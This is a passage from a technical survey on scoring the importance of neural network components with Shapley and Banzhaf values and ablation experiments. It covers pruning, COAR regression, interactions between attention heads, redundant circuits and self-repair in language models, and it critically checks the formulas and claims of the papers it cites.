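| Word labels, Arabic | 4 | 75.1% | 74.3% | 75.1% | 76.6% |
| Word labels, Chinese | 18 | 50.2% | 55.3% | 48.9% | 62.6% |

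The largest gain was 12.4 points, for word labels in Chinese, given in the paper's abstract as a relative improvement of 24.7%. Removing heads at random gained 5.1 points here, although Held and Yang describe random removal as useless or harmful in general. Part of the 12.4-point gain therefore does not depend on finding the right heads.

The paper's best evidence for language-specific heads comes from the fifth head of layer six. On sentence pairs, this head had a positive Shapley value for Swahili and a strongly negative one for each of the other 14 languages.

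Held and Yang also tested the whole ranking by removing heads progressively, starting with the lowest-scoring. Averaged over all stages of removal, accuracy was 5.8 points higher than with a random order, 1.6 points higher than with Shapley values from plain Monte Carlo sampling, and 0.6 points higher than with the gradient ranking. These leads were largest with 44% of the model left, at 20.9, 15.1 and 12.2 points. The gradient ranking did better after more than 80% of the heads were gone, although by then neither method kept accuracy well above chance.

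Truncation reduces computation, but that alone would not be expected to give it a lead over plain Monte Carlo sampling. The lead may come from ignoring coalitions with fewer than half of the heads, which matter little when pruning starts from an intact model. The plain estimates may also have been noisier, and the experiment does not separate these explanations. The Shapley scores had only a small average lead over the gradient ranking and took about 98 times as much computation.

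A more recent study, *Automated Attention Pattern Discovery at Scale in Large Language Models* (2026), used SHAP, a method for estimating Shapley values, to choose which attention heads to zero. Its ten tasks included predicting closing brackets, string literals and the ends of lines. Few heads had appreciable scores, so the researchers often zeroed fewer than their limit allowed.

### Experts and small networks

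In many large language models, each layer contains several blocks of neurons, called experts, and a router selects a few of them for each token. This design is called a mixture of experts. Dixit, Fakhar and colleagues (2025), in *Who Does What in Deep Learning?*, applied multi-perturbation Shapley analysis to Mixtral 8x7B, which has eight experts in each of 32 layers and uses two per layer for each token. They scored all 256 experts for their contributions to arithmetic, identifying languages and naming capital cities. The analysis used 1,000 random orders of the experts and took almost nine days on one graphics processor.

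One expert in an early layer had a very high value on every task. Ablating it reduced average accuracy by 16%, from 87.8%, whereas ablating the other seven experts in its layer together had no significant effect. The index and direct ablation both indicate that the model relies on this expert far more than on the rest of its layer. The expert is still not a veto component for the whole model, because the model was right most of the time without it.

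Dixit and colleagues then used the arithmetic scores to choose which experts to remove while the model solved school mathematics problems, on which its normal accuracy was about 65%. Removing the 70 lowest-scoring experts reduced accuracy by 14%, about as much as removing a single high-scoring one. Removing the top 40 reduced accuracy to zero. Removing only the lowest-scoring expert slightly improved it, perhaps because the router sometimes sends tokens to the wrong expert.

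They also showed that training can determine how heavily a network relies on a few neurons. They trained small networks with 200 hidden neurons to recognise handwritten digits, some with regularisation, a penalty on large weights that tends to leave many neurons contributing little. Ablating the 40 highest-scoring neurons reduced accuracy to chance in the regularised networks and to 50% in the unregularised ones. Ablating the other 160 did not affect the regularised networks and slightly harmed the unregularised ones. High scores for a few neurons thus reflected a real difference in how the networks worked.

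To summarise concentration in one number, Dixit and colleagues squared each neuron's value, divided each square by their sum, and calculated the entropy of the resulting shares. An index of 1 means all neurons contribute equally. Squaring prevents negative values from cancelling positive ones, but it also exaggerates inequality. If one neuron has half of the credit and 50 others have 1% each, the large neuron's share of the squares is 98% and the index is 0.04. Without squaring, the index would be 0.67.

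Individual scores also do not show which components depend on one another, as Dixit and colleagues acknowledge. Chowdhury, Nijasure and colleagues (2025), in *Hedonic Neurons*, therefore looked for stable groups of neurons in language models, where ablating a whole group has a different effect from the sum of its members' separate effects. Tseng, Kaul and colleagues (2026), in *Higher-order pruning of experts in mixture-of-experts language models*, estimated the error from removing a set of experts with a formula that includes interactions between them. Without the interaction terms, the formula reduces to REAP, a leading method that scores each expert separately. The full formula, whose scores are not Shapley values, led to better choices than REAP in models with up to 122 billion parameters, especially when a large share of the experts was removed.

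### Protecting filters while a network learns

Shapley values can also help a network retain what it has learned, which training on a new task tends to overwrite. Vahedifar, Ray and Zhang (2026), in *Shapley Neuron Values for Continual Learning*, estimated the filters' Shapley values after each task, froze the highest-scoring filters and trained only the rest on the next task.

After learning the ImageNet categories as ten successive tasks, their network reached 41.30% accuracy when choosing among all the categories, compared with 38.42% for the next-best method that stored no old images and did not enlarge the network. The paper's table of computing costs lists their network's accuracy in the same experiment as 39.42%, which would reduce the lead from 2.9 points to 1.0.

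On CIFAR-100, a smaller image dataset, the method had a much larger lead over a rival called WSN, which also freezes the parts of the network that earlier tasks need. Accuracy was 79.76% with Shapley values and 64.00% with WSN when the network was given each image's task and each task could use half of the network. Vahedifar and colleagues attribute the difference to the Shapley ranking, but WSN also differs in selecting individual weights instead of whole filters.

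Their clearest contribution to the estimation problem is a separate test of Ghorbani and Zou's two shortcuts, again on CIFAR-100:

| Method | Time to score filters after a task | Final accuracy | Variation in scores between runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain Monte Carlo | 5.2 minutes | 54.92% | 0.008 |
| With truncation | 2.6 minutes | 54.84% | 0.012 |
| With truncation and the bandit rule | 1.3 minutes | 54.70% | 0.018 |

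The shortcuts made scoring four times faster with almost no loss of accuracy, but the scores varied more than twice as much between runs. This variation matters little for freezing a large group of useful filters, but it could matter more for identifying exactly which filters rank highest.

### Shapley formulas without ablation

Some recent scores use Shapley's formula, or part of it, without measuring what a component does to the model's output. *Gradient-Stable Attention Heads Signal LLM Correctness* (2026) feeds measurements of a language model's heads into a separate classifier and uses SHAP values to show how much each head contributes to the classifier's prediction. A head can score highly because its behaviour is a good sign that the model will answer correctly, even if the head does nothing to produce the answer.

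In *SHAPE*, Zhang (2026) scored experts by how the router combines them. A combination's value is the number of times the router selects it during 25 examples of a task. To estimate the value without one expert, Zhang counted how many of the observed combinations contain the remaining experts, then scaled the count down so that it never exceeds the value of the full combination. An expert's score depends on the average difference between the value of a combination that includes it and the estimated value without it.

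The method worked well for pruning. Removing 40% of the experts from Qwen3-30B-A3B lowered average accuracy on seven tests only from 82.92% to 81.31%. Removing the least frequently used experts instead lowered it to 57.33%, and removing experts at random lowered it to 28.76%. But the scaling makes every score zero or higher, so the method cannot identify a harmful expert, like the one whose removal improved Mixtral's arithmetic.

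Bouchaffra (2026), in *A Game-Theoretic Free Energy Analysis of Higher-Order Synergy in Attention Heads*, scored heads by the positions to which they attend most strongly. The value of a coalition is the joint entropy of its heads' positions, which measures how unpredictable they are together. A head that attends to constantly changing positions can score highly even if later layers ignore its output. The score of head i is

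Hᵢ + ½ Σ I(i; j)

where Hᵢ is the head's own entropy and I(i; j) is its mutual information with another head j, meaning how much the positions of one reveal about those of the other.

The plus sign appears to be a mistake. The joint entropy of two heads is Hᵢ + Hⱼ − I(i; j), so in a game between just those two, the Shapley value of head i is Hᵢ − ½I(i; j). The paper's own general formula for interactions also gives a minus sign. If two identical heads each have an entropy of 1 bit, their Shapley values are 0.5 each, but Bouchaffra's formula gives each of them 1.5. An unrelated head with the same entropy gets 1, so pruning the lowest-scoring heads would remove it before either of the duplicates.

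The evidence for redundancy has another weakness. Bouchaffra used 500 examples and found that almost every pair of heads in the first layer of BERT, an older language model, had a mutual information of about 6.215. This is the natural logarithm of 500, the highest entropy that 500 examples can produce. The estimate reaches this maximum whenever neither head's sequence of positions repeats across examples, even if the heads have nothing in common.

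Bouchaffra tested the scores by removing heads from GPT-2. Removing the lowest-scoring 20% raised perplexity, which measures how poorly a model predicts text, from 28.4 to 33.4, compared with about 38.0 for random removal. When at most 12% were removed, random removal sometimes raised perplexity less. The advantage at 20% may come mainly from the term Hᵢ, since a head that attends to the same positions in every text probably carries less information about the text.

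## Banzhaf-style scores from random ablation

Neuron Shapley ablates filters one after another in a random order. In a simpler experiment, the researcher tosses a coin to decide whether to ablate each component, records the score, and repeats this many times. The researcher then fits a formula that predicts the score from which components were working. If the coin is fair and the formula simply adds an amount for each working component, the fitted amounts are estimates of the Banzhaf values.

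### Banzhaf values as regression coefficients

The formula gives each component a fixed amount, or coefficient, and adds up the amounts of those that work:

predicted score = b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

Here xᵢ is 1 if component i works and 0 if it does not. Real scores rarely fit this kind of sum exactly, so a researcher chooses the coefficients that minimize the average squared error over all 2ⁿ coalitions. Hammer and Holzman, in *Approximations of Pseudo-Boolean Functions; Applications to Game Theory* (1992), showed that these coefficients are the Banzhaf values.

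Marichal and Mathonet (2010), in *Weighted Banzhaf power and interaction indexes through weighted approximations of games*, extended the result to unfair coins. The argument is short. When the tosses are independent, the best coefficient for a component is the covariance of the score with xᵢ, divided by the variance of xᵢ. With a keep probability of p, this is

wᵢ = p(1 − p) · [average score with i on − average score with i off] / [p(1 − p)]

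The factor p(1 − p) cancels, leaving the expected gain fᵢ(p). These coefficients are the weighted Banzhaf values, and p = ½ gives the ordinary ones. A researcher can therefore use regression to measure the curve of expected gains, introduced earlier to compare indices, one value of p at a time. The Shapley value also solves a least-squares problem, but that problem needs special coalition weights and a constraint that the credits add up to the full score.

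For the four heads with weights 4, 3, 2 and 1 and a quota of 6, the best formula under fair coins is

predicted score = −5/16 + (5/8)x_A + (3/8)x_B + (3/8)x_C + (1/8)x_D

It predicts 1.19 for the intact network, which scores 1, and −0.31 for the empty one, which scores 0. For A and B together it predicts 0.69, although they win. Other keep probabilities give other coefficients and a better or worse fit:

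| Keep probability | Head A | Heads B and C, each | Head D | Variance explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.42 | 0.23 | 0.05 | 51% |
| 0.50 | 0.63 | 0.38 | 0.13 | 70% |
| 0.75 | 0.52 | 0.33 | 0.14 | 61% |
| 0.90 | 0.26 | 0.17 | 0.08 | 34% |
| 0.95 | 0.14 | 0.09 | 0.05 | 20% |

Head A gets five times as much credit as head D at p = 0.5, but only about three times as much at 0.95. As p approaches 1, every coefficient falls towards zero, which is each head's leave-one-out effect. The fit also gets worse, because this network fails only when at least two heads are off, and a sum of separate effects cannot represent that.

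### Resistance to noise

One argument for ablating each component with probability one half comes from research on training data. Researchers sometimes score each training example by how much it improves the model, which requires training a new model on each sampled subset of the data. Training involves random choices, so the same subset can give a different accuracy each time. Wang and Jia (2022), in *Data Banzhaf*, asked which index's ranking best withstands this noise.

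They compared semivalues, the family of measures that Dubey, Neyman and Weber described, which includes the Shapley value, the Banzhaf value and the leave-one-out effect. Wang and Jia considered pairs of players whose average effects differ by at least τ at every coalition size. They defined an index's safety margin as the smallest change to the table of 2ⁿ scores that could reverse the ranking of such a pair, measured as a Euclidean distance. The margins are:

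- Leave-one-out effect: τ
- Shapley value: less than τ(n − 1)
- Banzhaf value: τ · 2^(n/2 − 1), the largest of any semivalue

With 20 players, these come to τ, about 13τ and 512τ. They differ because the most damaging noise falls on the coalitions with the most weight. The leave-one-out effect depends on the scores of the full set and the sets that lack one player, so a small error in one of those scores can reverse a ranking. The Banzhaf value gives every coalition the same small weight, so no single score has that much influence.

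In an experiment with 20 images, five of them mislabelled, Wang and Jia estimated the values five times with different random training choices. The average rank correlation between runs was 0.856 for the Banzhaf value, 0.038 for the Shapley value and 0.001 for the leave-one-out effect. The Banzhaf value was best or joint best on 11 of 13 datasets when Wang and Jia used the values to weight examples during training, but best on only six when they used them to find mislabelled examples.

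All of these tests used training data, and there are three reasons not to extend their conclusion to neurons and heads. First, a trained network with a fixed replacement value always gives the same score for the same input and coalition, so there is no randomness from training. Second, the large margin partly reflects scale, since noise of size τ in every coalition has a Euclidean length of τ · 2^(n/2), twice the Banzhaf margin. Third, and most importantly, the theorem requires the two players to differ by τ at every coalition size. If a network stops working when half of its components are off, no two components differ much at that size, and the guaranteed margin is close to zero.

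### Estimating the values

The regression theorem suggests estimating component i's Banzhaf value as the average score of the runs with i on minus the average score of the runs with i off. Each run then contributes to the estimate for every component. Wang and Jia proposed this method and proved that the number of runs needed for a given accuracy grows only logarithmically with n. They also argued that no other semivalue is a difference of two such averages. The derivation above contradicts this, because keeping each component independently with any probability p gives fᵢ(p) as the same difference of averages.

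Liu, Witter and colleagues (2024), in *Kernel Banzhaf*, solved the regression itself on a random sample of coalitions. They presented this as a new formulation and described Hammer and Holzman's as limited to voting games, although Hammer and Holzman's paper covers any real-valued score. Their main practical addition is paired sampling, which runs each sampled coalition together with its complement, so every component is on in exactly half the runs.

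Liu and colleagues tested the estimators on eight datasets with between 8 and 241 input features, allowing 20 evaluations per feature, and compared the estimates with the exact values. For the dataset with 100 features, the median relative squared error was 0.0005 for Kernel Banzhaf, 0.0114 for plain sampling of one feature's gains at a time, and 0.0533 for the difference of averages. The three methods ranked in the same order on all eight datasets. Wang and Jia had earlier found the difference of averages more accurate than plain sampling, but they tested on a synthetic dataset with only ten points.

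The two results are compatible. In a difference of averages, the effects of all the other players add noise. Plain sampling holds the other players fixed, so its only noise comes from variation in the player's own gain, and it is better when gains hardly vary between coalitions. Regression estimates all the effects together, which removes the noise from the other players' effects. If the score is a plain sum of the players' effects, regression recovers the values exactly from about n runs.

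Liu and colleagues tested input features. The regression would work the same way for network components, but pairing each coalition with its complement suits only sampling that includes each component with probability one half, because the complement of a coalition with 95% of a network's components has only 5% of them.

### COAR

The most thorough test on components is COAR (component attribution via regression), the method in Shah and colleagues' paper. It works on one example at a time, such as a single photograph:

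1. Choose a random subset that contains a fixed fraction of the components, usually 5–10%.
2. Set the weights of those components to zero, run the model and record the correct-class margin.
3. Repeat this tens of thousands of times with new subsets.
4. Fit the linear formula to the margins. Each component's coefficient is its score for that example.

Shah and colleagues then drew new subsets and checked whether the formula predicted the margins after those ablations. The correlations between predicted and actual margins, averaged over examples, were:

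| Model | Components | Share ablated | Runs per example | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, small images | 2,306 filters | 10% | 50,000 | 0.74 |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 22,720 filters | 5% | 100,000 | 0.65 |
| GPT-2, simple stories | 64,512 weight vectors | 2.5% | 200,000 | 0.85 |
| Phi-2, yes-or-no questions | 55,552 blocks of weight vectors | 2.5% | 100,000 | 0.66 |

On ResNet-50, the best alternative to COAR was adding up leave-one-out effects, which gave a correlation of 0.34 with the true results, compared with 0.65 for COAR. Two gradient-based methods, including the neuron conductance that Ghorbani and Zou had used as a baseline, did worse.

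The comparison favours COAR in one respect, because the test subsets were the same size as the ones used to fit the formula. Leave-one-out effects come from removing one filter at a time, but here they were used to predict the effect of removing 1,136 at once. COAR was also ahead at the other fractions that Shah and colleagues tried, however, and its lead on ImageNet did not depend on extra computation. It still beat leave-one-out there with 20,000 runs, which is a fifth of its usual number and fewer than the 22,720 single ablations that leave-one-out requires.

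A correlation of 0.65 means the formula accounts for about 42% of the variance in the margins. The rest comes from interactions between filters and from sampling error, since there are only about four runs per coefficient. The scores are therefore good evidence about which filters matter in a lightly damaged network, but they do not fully explain the margin.

Shah and colleagues also used the scores to choose which components to ablate to change a model's behaviour, which tests the scores directly. For each component, they compared the average score on a few target examples with the average on some reference examples, and ablated the components with the largest differences. Ablating eight of ResNet-50's filters lowered its accuracy on chain-link fences from 66% to 20% without affecting overall accuracy. In a ResNet-18 that misclassified images containing a hidden trigger, ablating 25 filters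 raised accuracy on those images from 37% to 84%. In a model that recognised blond hair poorly in men, ablating 26 filters raised accuracy on the worst group from 47% to 85% but lowered overall test accuracy by 5%.

#### How COAR relates to the Banzhaf value

The regression theorem implies that COAR is closely connected to power indices, although Shah and colleagues do not present it as one. If COAR ablated each filter independently with 5% probability, its coefficients would estimate weighted Banzhaf values at p = 0.95. For the ResNet-18, the corresponding p is 0.90.

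The match is not exact because COAR ablates a fixed number of components in each run, but this makes little difference to the ranking in a large network. Independent tosses on ResNet-50 would ablate 1,136 filters on average and between about 1,070 and 1,200 in 95% of runs, so nearly all the coalitions would be close to COAR's fixed size.

However, fixing the number of working components leaves the scores without a defined zero point. Adding 1 to every coefficient and subtracting that number from b does not change any prediction. Because switching one component on in effect means switching another off, least squares can determine how much better one component is than another, but not how much either contributes. The common level of the coefficients depends on the solver's conventions.

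If exactly two heads of the four-head network work in each run, only the pairs A with B and A with C win. The best-fitting coefficients, centred on zero, are then ½ for A, 0 for B and C, and −½ for D. Adding D never does harm, but its score is negative because it is worse than the average head. A researcher who wants to identify harmful components by the sign of their scores should therefore use a separate coin toss to decide whether to ablate each component.

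#### COAR for attention heads

*Interpreting Attention Heads for Image-to-Text Information Flow in Large Vision-Language Models* (Kim, Kang and colleagues, 2025) adapted COAR to the heads of ten models that answer questions about pictures. The task was to name the main object. An ablated head received an average in place of the information from the image, so it could still process the text. The score was the logit of the right answer, rescaled so that it was 0 with all heads ablated and 1 with none.

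Ablating heads one at a time revealed little. In 80% of cases in one model, LLaVA-1.5-7B, no single head accounted for more than 5% of the logit difference. The linear formula, by contrast, explained more than 77% of the variance on average in every model. Kim and colleagues also switched heads on in order, starting with the highest-scoring. They needed fewer heads to reach a score of 0.8 when they ranked heads by regression than when they ranked them by single ablations or by attention to the image.

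### Interactions between heads

A linear formula has no term for the joint effect of two components. *SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the problem with words as the players. In the sentence "Her acting never fails to impress", methods that score words separately give positive credit to both "never" and "fails", although the positive meaning comes from their combination. SPEX searches for a small number of important combinations among up to about 1,000 players, but it can need tens of thousands of runs.

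Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *ProxySPEX*, reduced the number of runs about tenfold and applied the method to attention heads. They fit a set of decision trees to predict the score from the list of working players, then extract the main effects and interactions from the trees. This works well when large interactions build on smaller ones among the same players. Butler and colleagues found that pattern in experiments on words and image patches but did not test for it separately in heads.

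The model was Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which has 32 layers of 32 heads, and the task was a set of 231 multiple-choice questions on American history. Butler and colleagues studied layers 1–3, 14–16 and 30–32 as three separate groups of 96 heads each. They drew 5,000 random subsets of a group, with every subset equally likely, and set the output of the other heads in the group to zero. They then scaled up the remaining output of each layer to make up for the missing heads. The value function was accuracy on 120 of the questions. Collecting the data took about two and a half hours on one graphics processor.

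Because every subset was equally likely, the single-head terms of the result are Banzhaf values, apart from a constant factor. Butler and colleagues compared the method with the lasso, a linear regression that shrinks small coefficients to zero. The lasso's coefficients here are in effect estimates of the Banzhaf values, shrunk toward zero, so the comparison shows what interactions add to a Banzhaf-style ranking.

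Butler and colleagues used each fitted formula to choose which heads to keep, then measured accuracy on the other 111 questions. The heads chosen with ProxySPEX gave higher accuracy than those chosen with the lasso at every level of pruning tested, in all three groups. They also beat the best of 5,000 random subsets of the same size. The test questions covered only one subject and each counted for almost a percentage point, so the consistency of the result is more persuasive than the size of any one gap.

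Interactions made up a larger part of the fitted formula in later layers, and the increase came mainly from interactions between heads in the same layer. Some of this same-layer interaction may come from the scaling step, which multiplies a head's output by a factor that depends on how many other heads in its layer are working, so heads in the same layer interact even if they otherwise would not. Butler and colleagues used the same scaling rule for all three groups, so the rule does not by itself explain the increase, although its effect could differ between layers.

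Interactions, like single scores, depend on the keep probability. Marichal and Mathonet give the example of three players, any two of whom can win. The interaction between two players is the amount they add together beyond their separate gains. It averages 1 − 2p, where p is the chance that the third player is present. This is −0.8 at p = 0.9, because the third player is usually present and the other two are backups for each other, and +0.8 at p = 0.1, because the two usually need each other. At p = 0.5 the two cases cancel to zero, so a regression fitted at that probability can miss pairs of heads that are backups in the intact model.

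### Why fair coins fail for large networks

The main problem with the ordinary Banzhaf value is that removing half of a network's components often breaks the network, as with Inception-v3. The removal curve is then flat at p = ½, so the Banzhaf values sum to almost zero. If no component does harm, each value must also be close to zero. Otherwise, positive and negative values may cancel, but they still describe a network that no longer performs the task.

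Sampling error does not vanish with the values. If σ is the standard deviation of the score between runs, the difference of averages for one component has a standard error of about

σ / √(m · p(1 − p))

after m runs. Consider a classifier with 1,000 categories whose half-ablated versions are right once in 1,000 images, as if by chance. With 100,000 runs on one image each, the standard error at p = ½ is about 0.0002. That is five times the average Shapley value of a filter in Inception-v3, and the true Banzhaf values would probably be much smaller than that average. A list of the "top" filters by estimated Banzhaf value would then mostly be a list of lucky ones.

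ProxySPEX could switch off each player with probability one half because its players, 96 attention heads, were only a small part of the model. This removes about 48 of the model's 1,024 heads at a time, so more than 95% still work. Applying the same probability to every head would have been much harsher, removing about half of them.

### Choosing the keep probability

A researcher should therefore measure the removal curve before fitting any scores. Doing so takes few runs compared with the regression and shows how much random damage the network can survive. To set the ablation fraction for COAR, Shah and colleagues measured how far accuracy fell after random ablations and how closely the damaged model's margins still correlated with the original ones. Ablating 15% of components sharply reduced the accuracy of both ResNets but not that of a vision transformer, so a p that suits one architecture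 can be too low for another.

Within the range where the network still works, the right value of p depends on the question. Shah and colleagues fitted COAR to ResNet-50 twice, once with 5% of filters ablated and once with 10%. The 5% scores were better at predicting the effects of small ablations, and the 10% scores were better for large ones. For predicting what happens when a few components fail in a working model, p should be close to 1. For deciding how to prune a network to 70% of its size, it makes more sense to fit the scores with about 70% of components working, provided that the network still works at that level.

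Moving p closer to 1 turns each component off in fewer runs, so for the same σ, matching the precision of p = 0.5 takes about five times as many runs at 0.95 and 25 times as many at 0.99. Scores for components with backups also approach zero as p nears 1. In a network that needs any 80 of 100 equal components, a component's weighted Banzhaf value is 0.099 at p = 0.8, where the removal curve is steep. It falls to 0.001 at 0.9 and to 0.00000007 at 0.95, because the 20 spare components almost always cover the losses. It is even smaller at 0.5, because the network almost always fails.

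A graded score such as the margin reduces this problem, because it can fall with each ablated component even while the answer stays correct. This is a good reason to fit COAR to margins.

Milder ablation can also widen the range of ablation fractions over which the fitted formula is usable. When Shah and colleagues halved the outputs of the ResNet-18's filters instead of zeroing them, the formula reached a correlation above 0.75 for most fractions between 1% and 40%. The scores were similar to those from zero ablation and also predicted its effects. This agreement is encouraging, but it comes from one small network, and halving a component's output could miss a failure that occurs only when the output is gone.

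The safest approach is to fit the scores at two or more keep probabilities and report them all. The ranking can depend on this choice alone, as in the earlier eight-head example, where two heads swap ranks at about p = 0.57. If a component leads at p = 0.9, 0.95 and 0.98, its rank probably holds for light ablation in general. If it leads at only one value, any claim about its importance should state that value.

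## What ablation shows about how widely a computation is shared

Fitting scores to random ablations takes thousands of runs. Many claims about whether few or many components produce an answer come from simpler experiments, in which a researcher ablates one component or group and checks whether the network still works. Four such experiments are common, and each tests something different.

### Four tests

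| Test | Question | Example: heads A, B, C and D with weights 4, 3, 2 and 1, quota 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Ablate one component | Does the intact network need it? | The answer stays right without any one head |
| Ablate a chosen group | Can the rest manage without the whole group? | Without A and D the total is 5, and the answer is wrong |
| Ablate random groups of the same size | How well does the network tolerate losing that many components? | The answer is wrong for four of the six pairs |
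| Keep only a chosen group | Is the group sufficient? | A and B are sufficient (7), but A and D are not (5) |

The failure without A and D shows that the network needs at least one of them, but not that it needs both or that the two could produce the answer alone. It also doesn't set this pair apart, since ablating most other pairs has the same effect. Ablating random groups tests whether the chosen group is unusual, so it matters that ablating 20 random filters did no harm in the Neuron Shapley experiments.

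A group and the rest of the network can both be insufficient. A and D total 5, and so do B and C, so neither pair is enough. The same can happen with circuits, which are groups of components, or of the connections (edges) between them, that researchers have identified as performing a task. *Query Circuits* (2025) kept only the edges outside each circuit and found that they reproduced the model's behaviour poorly, but some of the circuits also did poorly alone. A low score for the remainder therefore shows that the remainder is insufficient, not that the circuit is sufficient.

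A group can also be sufficient without being necessary, as when any one of twelve equal components is enough.

### Coleman's two measures

Coleman's power to prevent action and power to initiate action extend the ideas of necessity and sufficiency to damaged networks. The power to prevent is a component's number of swings divided by the number of winning coalitions, and it equals 1 for a veto component. The power to initiate is the number of swings divided by the number of losing coalitions, and it equals 1 for a component that wins alone.

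In a network of twelve equal components, each component has the same Banzhaf index whether the network needs only one of them or all twelve, but Coleman's measures differ between the two cases. If any one component is enough, 4,095 of the 4,096 coalitions win, so each component's power to prevent is 1/4,095 and its power to initiate is 1. If the network needs all twelve, each component's power to prevent is 1 and its power to initiate is 1/4,095.

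A researcher can calculate both measures at any keep probability p. With f(p) for the chance that the network wins and fᵢ(p) for the chance that component i has a swing,

power to prevent = p · fᵢ(p) / f(p)

power to initiate = (1 − p) · fᵢ(p) / (1 − f(p))

Coleman's original measures are the values at p = ½. If the intact network wins and the fully ablated one loses, the power to prevent approaches the leave-one-out effect as p approaches 1, and the power to initiate approaches the component's score alone as p approaches 0.

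In the example, head A has values of 0.24 and 0.72 at p = 0.9. Ablating A alone changes nothing, but if each head fails one time in ten, restoring A would correct 72% of the wrong answers.

Researchers also run restoration experiments on language models. A removal experiment starts from a normal prompt and replaces some activity with activity from an altered prompt, while a restoration experiment starts from the altered prompt and puts the normal activity back. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, showed that each method misses some components. If either of two components is enough to produce the answer (an OR gate), removing one changes nothing, but restoring one brings the answer back. If the network needs both (an AND gate), removing one breaks the answer, but restoring one does nothing. Both methods detect components whose contributions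 add together.

They used the two methods to sort the connections in GPT-2 small on the Mary-and-John task. OR gates almost always joined heads with the same function, while AND gates usually joined heads with different functions. Additive connections affected the output most. The proportions of the three types depended heavily on the search method, so the experiment does not show how common backups are.

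### Evidence that components share the work

Early evidence came from removing attention heads one at a time. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) notes that Michel and colleagues showed in 2019 that individual heads can be ablated without much loss of performance. This shows only that none of those heads has a veto. They might be useless, add small amounts to an already safe margin, or each have a backup.

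Ablating groups of components helps to tell these cases apart. A simple measure divides the damage from ablating a group by the sum of the damage from ablating each member alone. This ratio is 1 if the contributions add. It is ½ for two components that are both indispensable, because losing either one already does all the damage, and above 1 for components that back each other up.

Kendiukhov (2026), in *Exhaustive Circuit Mapping of a Single-Cell Foundation Model Reveals Massive Redundancy*, reported this ratio for Geneformer, a transformer trained on gene activity in single cells. The study ablated features, which are patterns of activity that a second network had extracted from a layer's output, rather than neurons or heads. It measured damage as the change in features of a later layer. The ratio was 0.74 across 20 pairs of features and 0.59 across eight triples. Only 7 of 5,000 measured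 effects of ablating a triple were larger than the sum of the separate effects.

These ratios show that features linked to the same biological process have overlapping effects. Kendiukhov interprets this as massive redundancy, but if the features were backups, losing the second would do more harm than losing the first, and the ratio would be above 1. A ratio below 1 means that the second loss does less harm, either because the features depend on one another or because the first loss has already caused most of the possible change. The experiment therefore gives no reason to think that the model could lose one of these features without harm. The number of effects also varied between features. In one layer, 72 of 4,065 features each had more than 1,000 significant effects on later features, compared with an average of 343.

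Backup is clearer in GPT-2 small. On the Mary-and-John task, three name mover heads copy the right name to the output, and eight other heads can take over from them. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) found in *Conditional Co-Ablation* that ablating the three name movers reduced the right name's average lead only from 2.57 to 2.29 logits. Ablating them together with the eight backups did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the separate effects.

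#### Several circuits for one task

Researchers can also look for different groups that can each perform a task alone. Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, did this by penalising a search for reusing edges it had already chosen. In GPT-2 they found two circuits for the Mary-and-John task, with 1,158 and 1,289 edges out of about 32,500. With all other edges set to zero, each circuit ranked the right name above the wrong one every time. The two shared only 96 edges, or 4.1% of the edges in either. Twenty such searches produced circuits that averaged 99.6% accuracy and had only 11 edges common to all. Tests of grammar and code completion gave similar results. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) also reports interchangeable circuits in Pythia language models with up to 1.4 billion parameters.

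Chen, Jin and colleagues conclude that no single mechanism is responsible for the task, but the removal test complicates this conclusion. Each circuit is sufficient for the task, yet when they removed either one, the rest of the network was right only about 46% of the time, slightly worse than guessing between the two names. The network could not make up for the loss of either circuit, even though removing the first left all but 96 of the second's edges in place. Either those 96 edges matter a great deal, or many of the other edges do harm when the first circuit is missing. The search also favoured circuits whose removal broke the task.

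An even smaller circuit shows why sufficiency can mislead. Its three edges form a chain from the input through the first MLP block and one attention head to the output, and they alone give the right answer 86.7% of the time. In the otherwise intact model, cutting any one of them reduced accuracy by at most 0.2 points, so a leave-one-out test would miss all three. Cutting any two reduced accuracy to about 31%, which is well below chance, so the damaged model usually picks the wrong name.

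The head in this chain, 10.7, appears to be one of the two that *Copy Suppression* (2023) lists as negative heads, which lower the correct name's score in the intact model. It probably succeeds alone because it suppresses names. Without the edges that steer its attention, it would suppress John, which appears twice, more than Mary, which appears once, and so rank Mary higher for a reason unrelated to its normal role.

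Spare circuits have not been found for every task. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) studied how four models represent the difference between living and non-living things. The researchers removed the circuit they had found, searched again, and found no strong, compact replacement. The result was the same when they removed only the 20 most necessary edges. However, their search used gradient-based estimates, which according to Chen, Yang and colleagues miss OR gates altogether, so it could have missed several weak components that back each other up.

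### Self-repair

When a network still works after an ablation, the remaining components may be behaving as before, or they may have changed their output in response, which is called self-repair. Researchers measure self-repair by comparing a component's direct effect, the amount its own output adds to the correct token's logit, with the fall in that logit after ablation. In an example from Rushing and Nanda, a head has a direct effect of 0.5, but ablating it lowers the logit by only 0.2 because changes elsewhere in the network make up for the other 0.3.

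In *The Hydra Effect* (2023), McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues ablated whole attention layers in a 7-billion-parameter model while it completed 1,209 factual statements. When the ablated layer was in the middle of the model, later layers restored about 70% of the lost logit. Some of this came from a later attention layer that contributed more. The rest came from late MLP blocks, which normally reduce the leading token's logit and now reduced it less. The model was trained without dropout, so self-repair does not require training with missing components.

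Rushing and Nanda ablated single heads in several models on ordinary text. Self-repair was common in later layers, but it was usually incomplete and varied greatly from one token to the next. Sometimes the logit rose after the ablation. Part of the self-repair came from the final normalisation step, which divides the residual stream by a measure of its size. Removing a head's output usually makes the stream smaller, so the division enlarges everything that remains. By a rough estimate, this rescaling alone made up for about 30% of a head's direct effect.

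#### Backups or counterweights

Self-repair can occur because a backup component contributes more or because an opposing component suppresses less, and both happen in GPT-2 small. When Gong and colleagues ablated the name movers, the direct contribution of the eight backups rose from 0.57 to 1.68 logits. Holding the backups at their normal output reduced the correct name's lead by another 0.57 logits, which confirms that their increased contribution had preserved part of that lead. But *Copy Suppression* attributes 39% of the self-repair to the two negative heads, which have less to suppress after the name movers are ablated.

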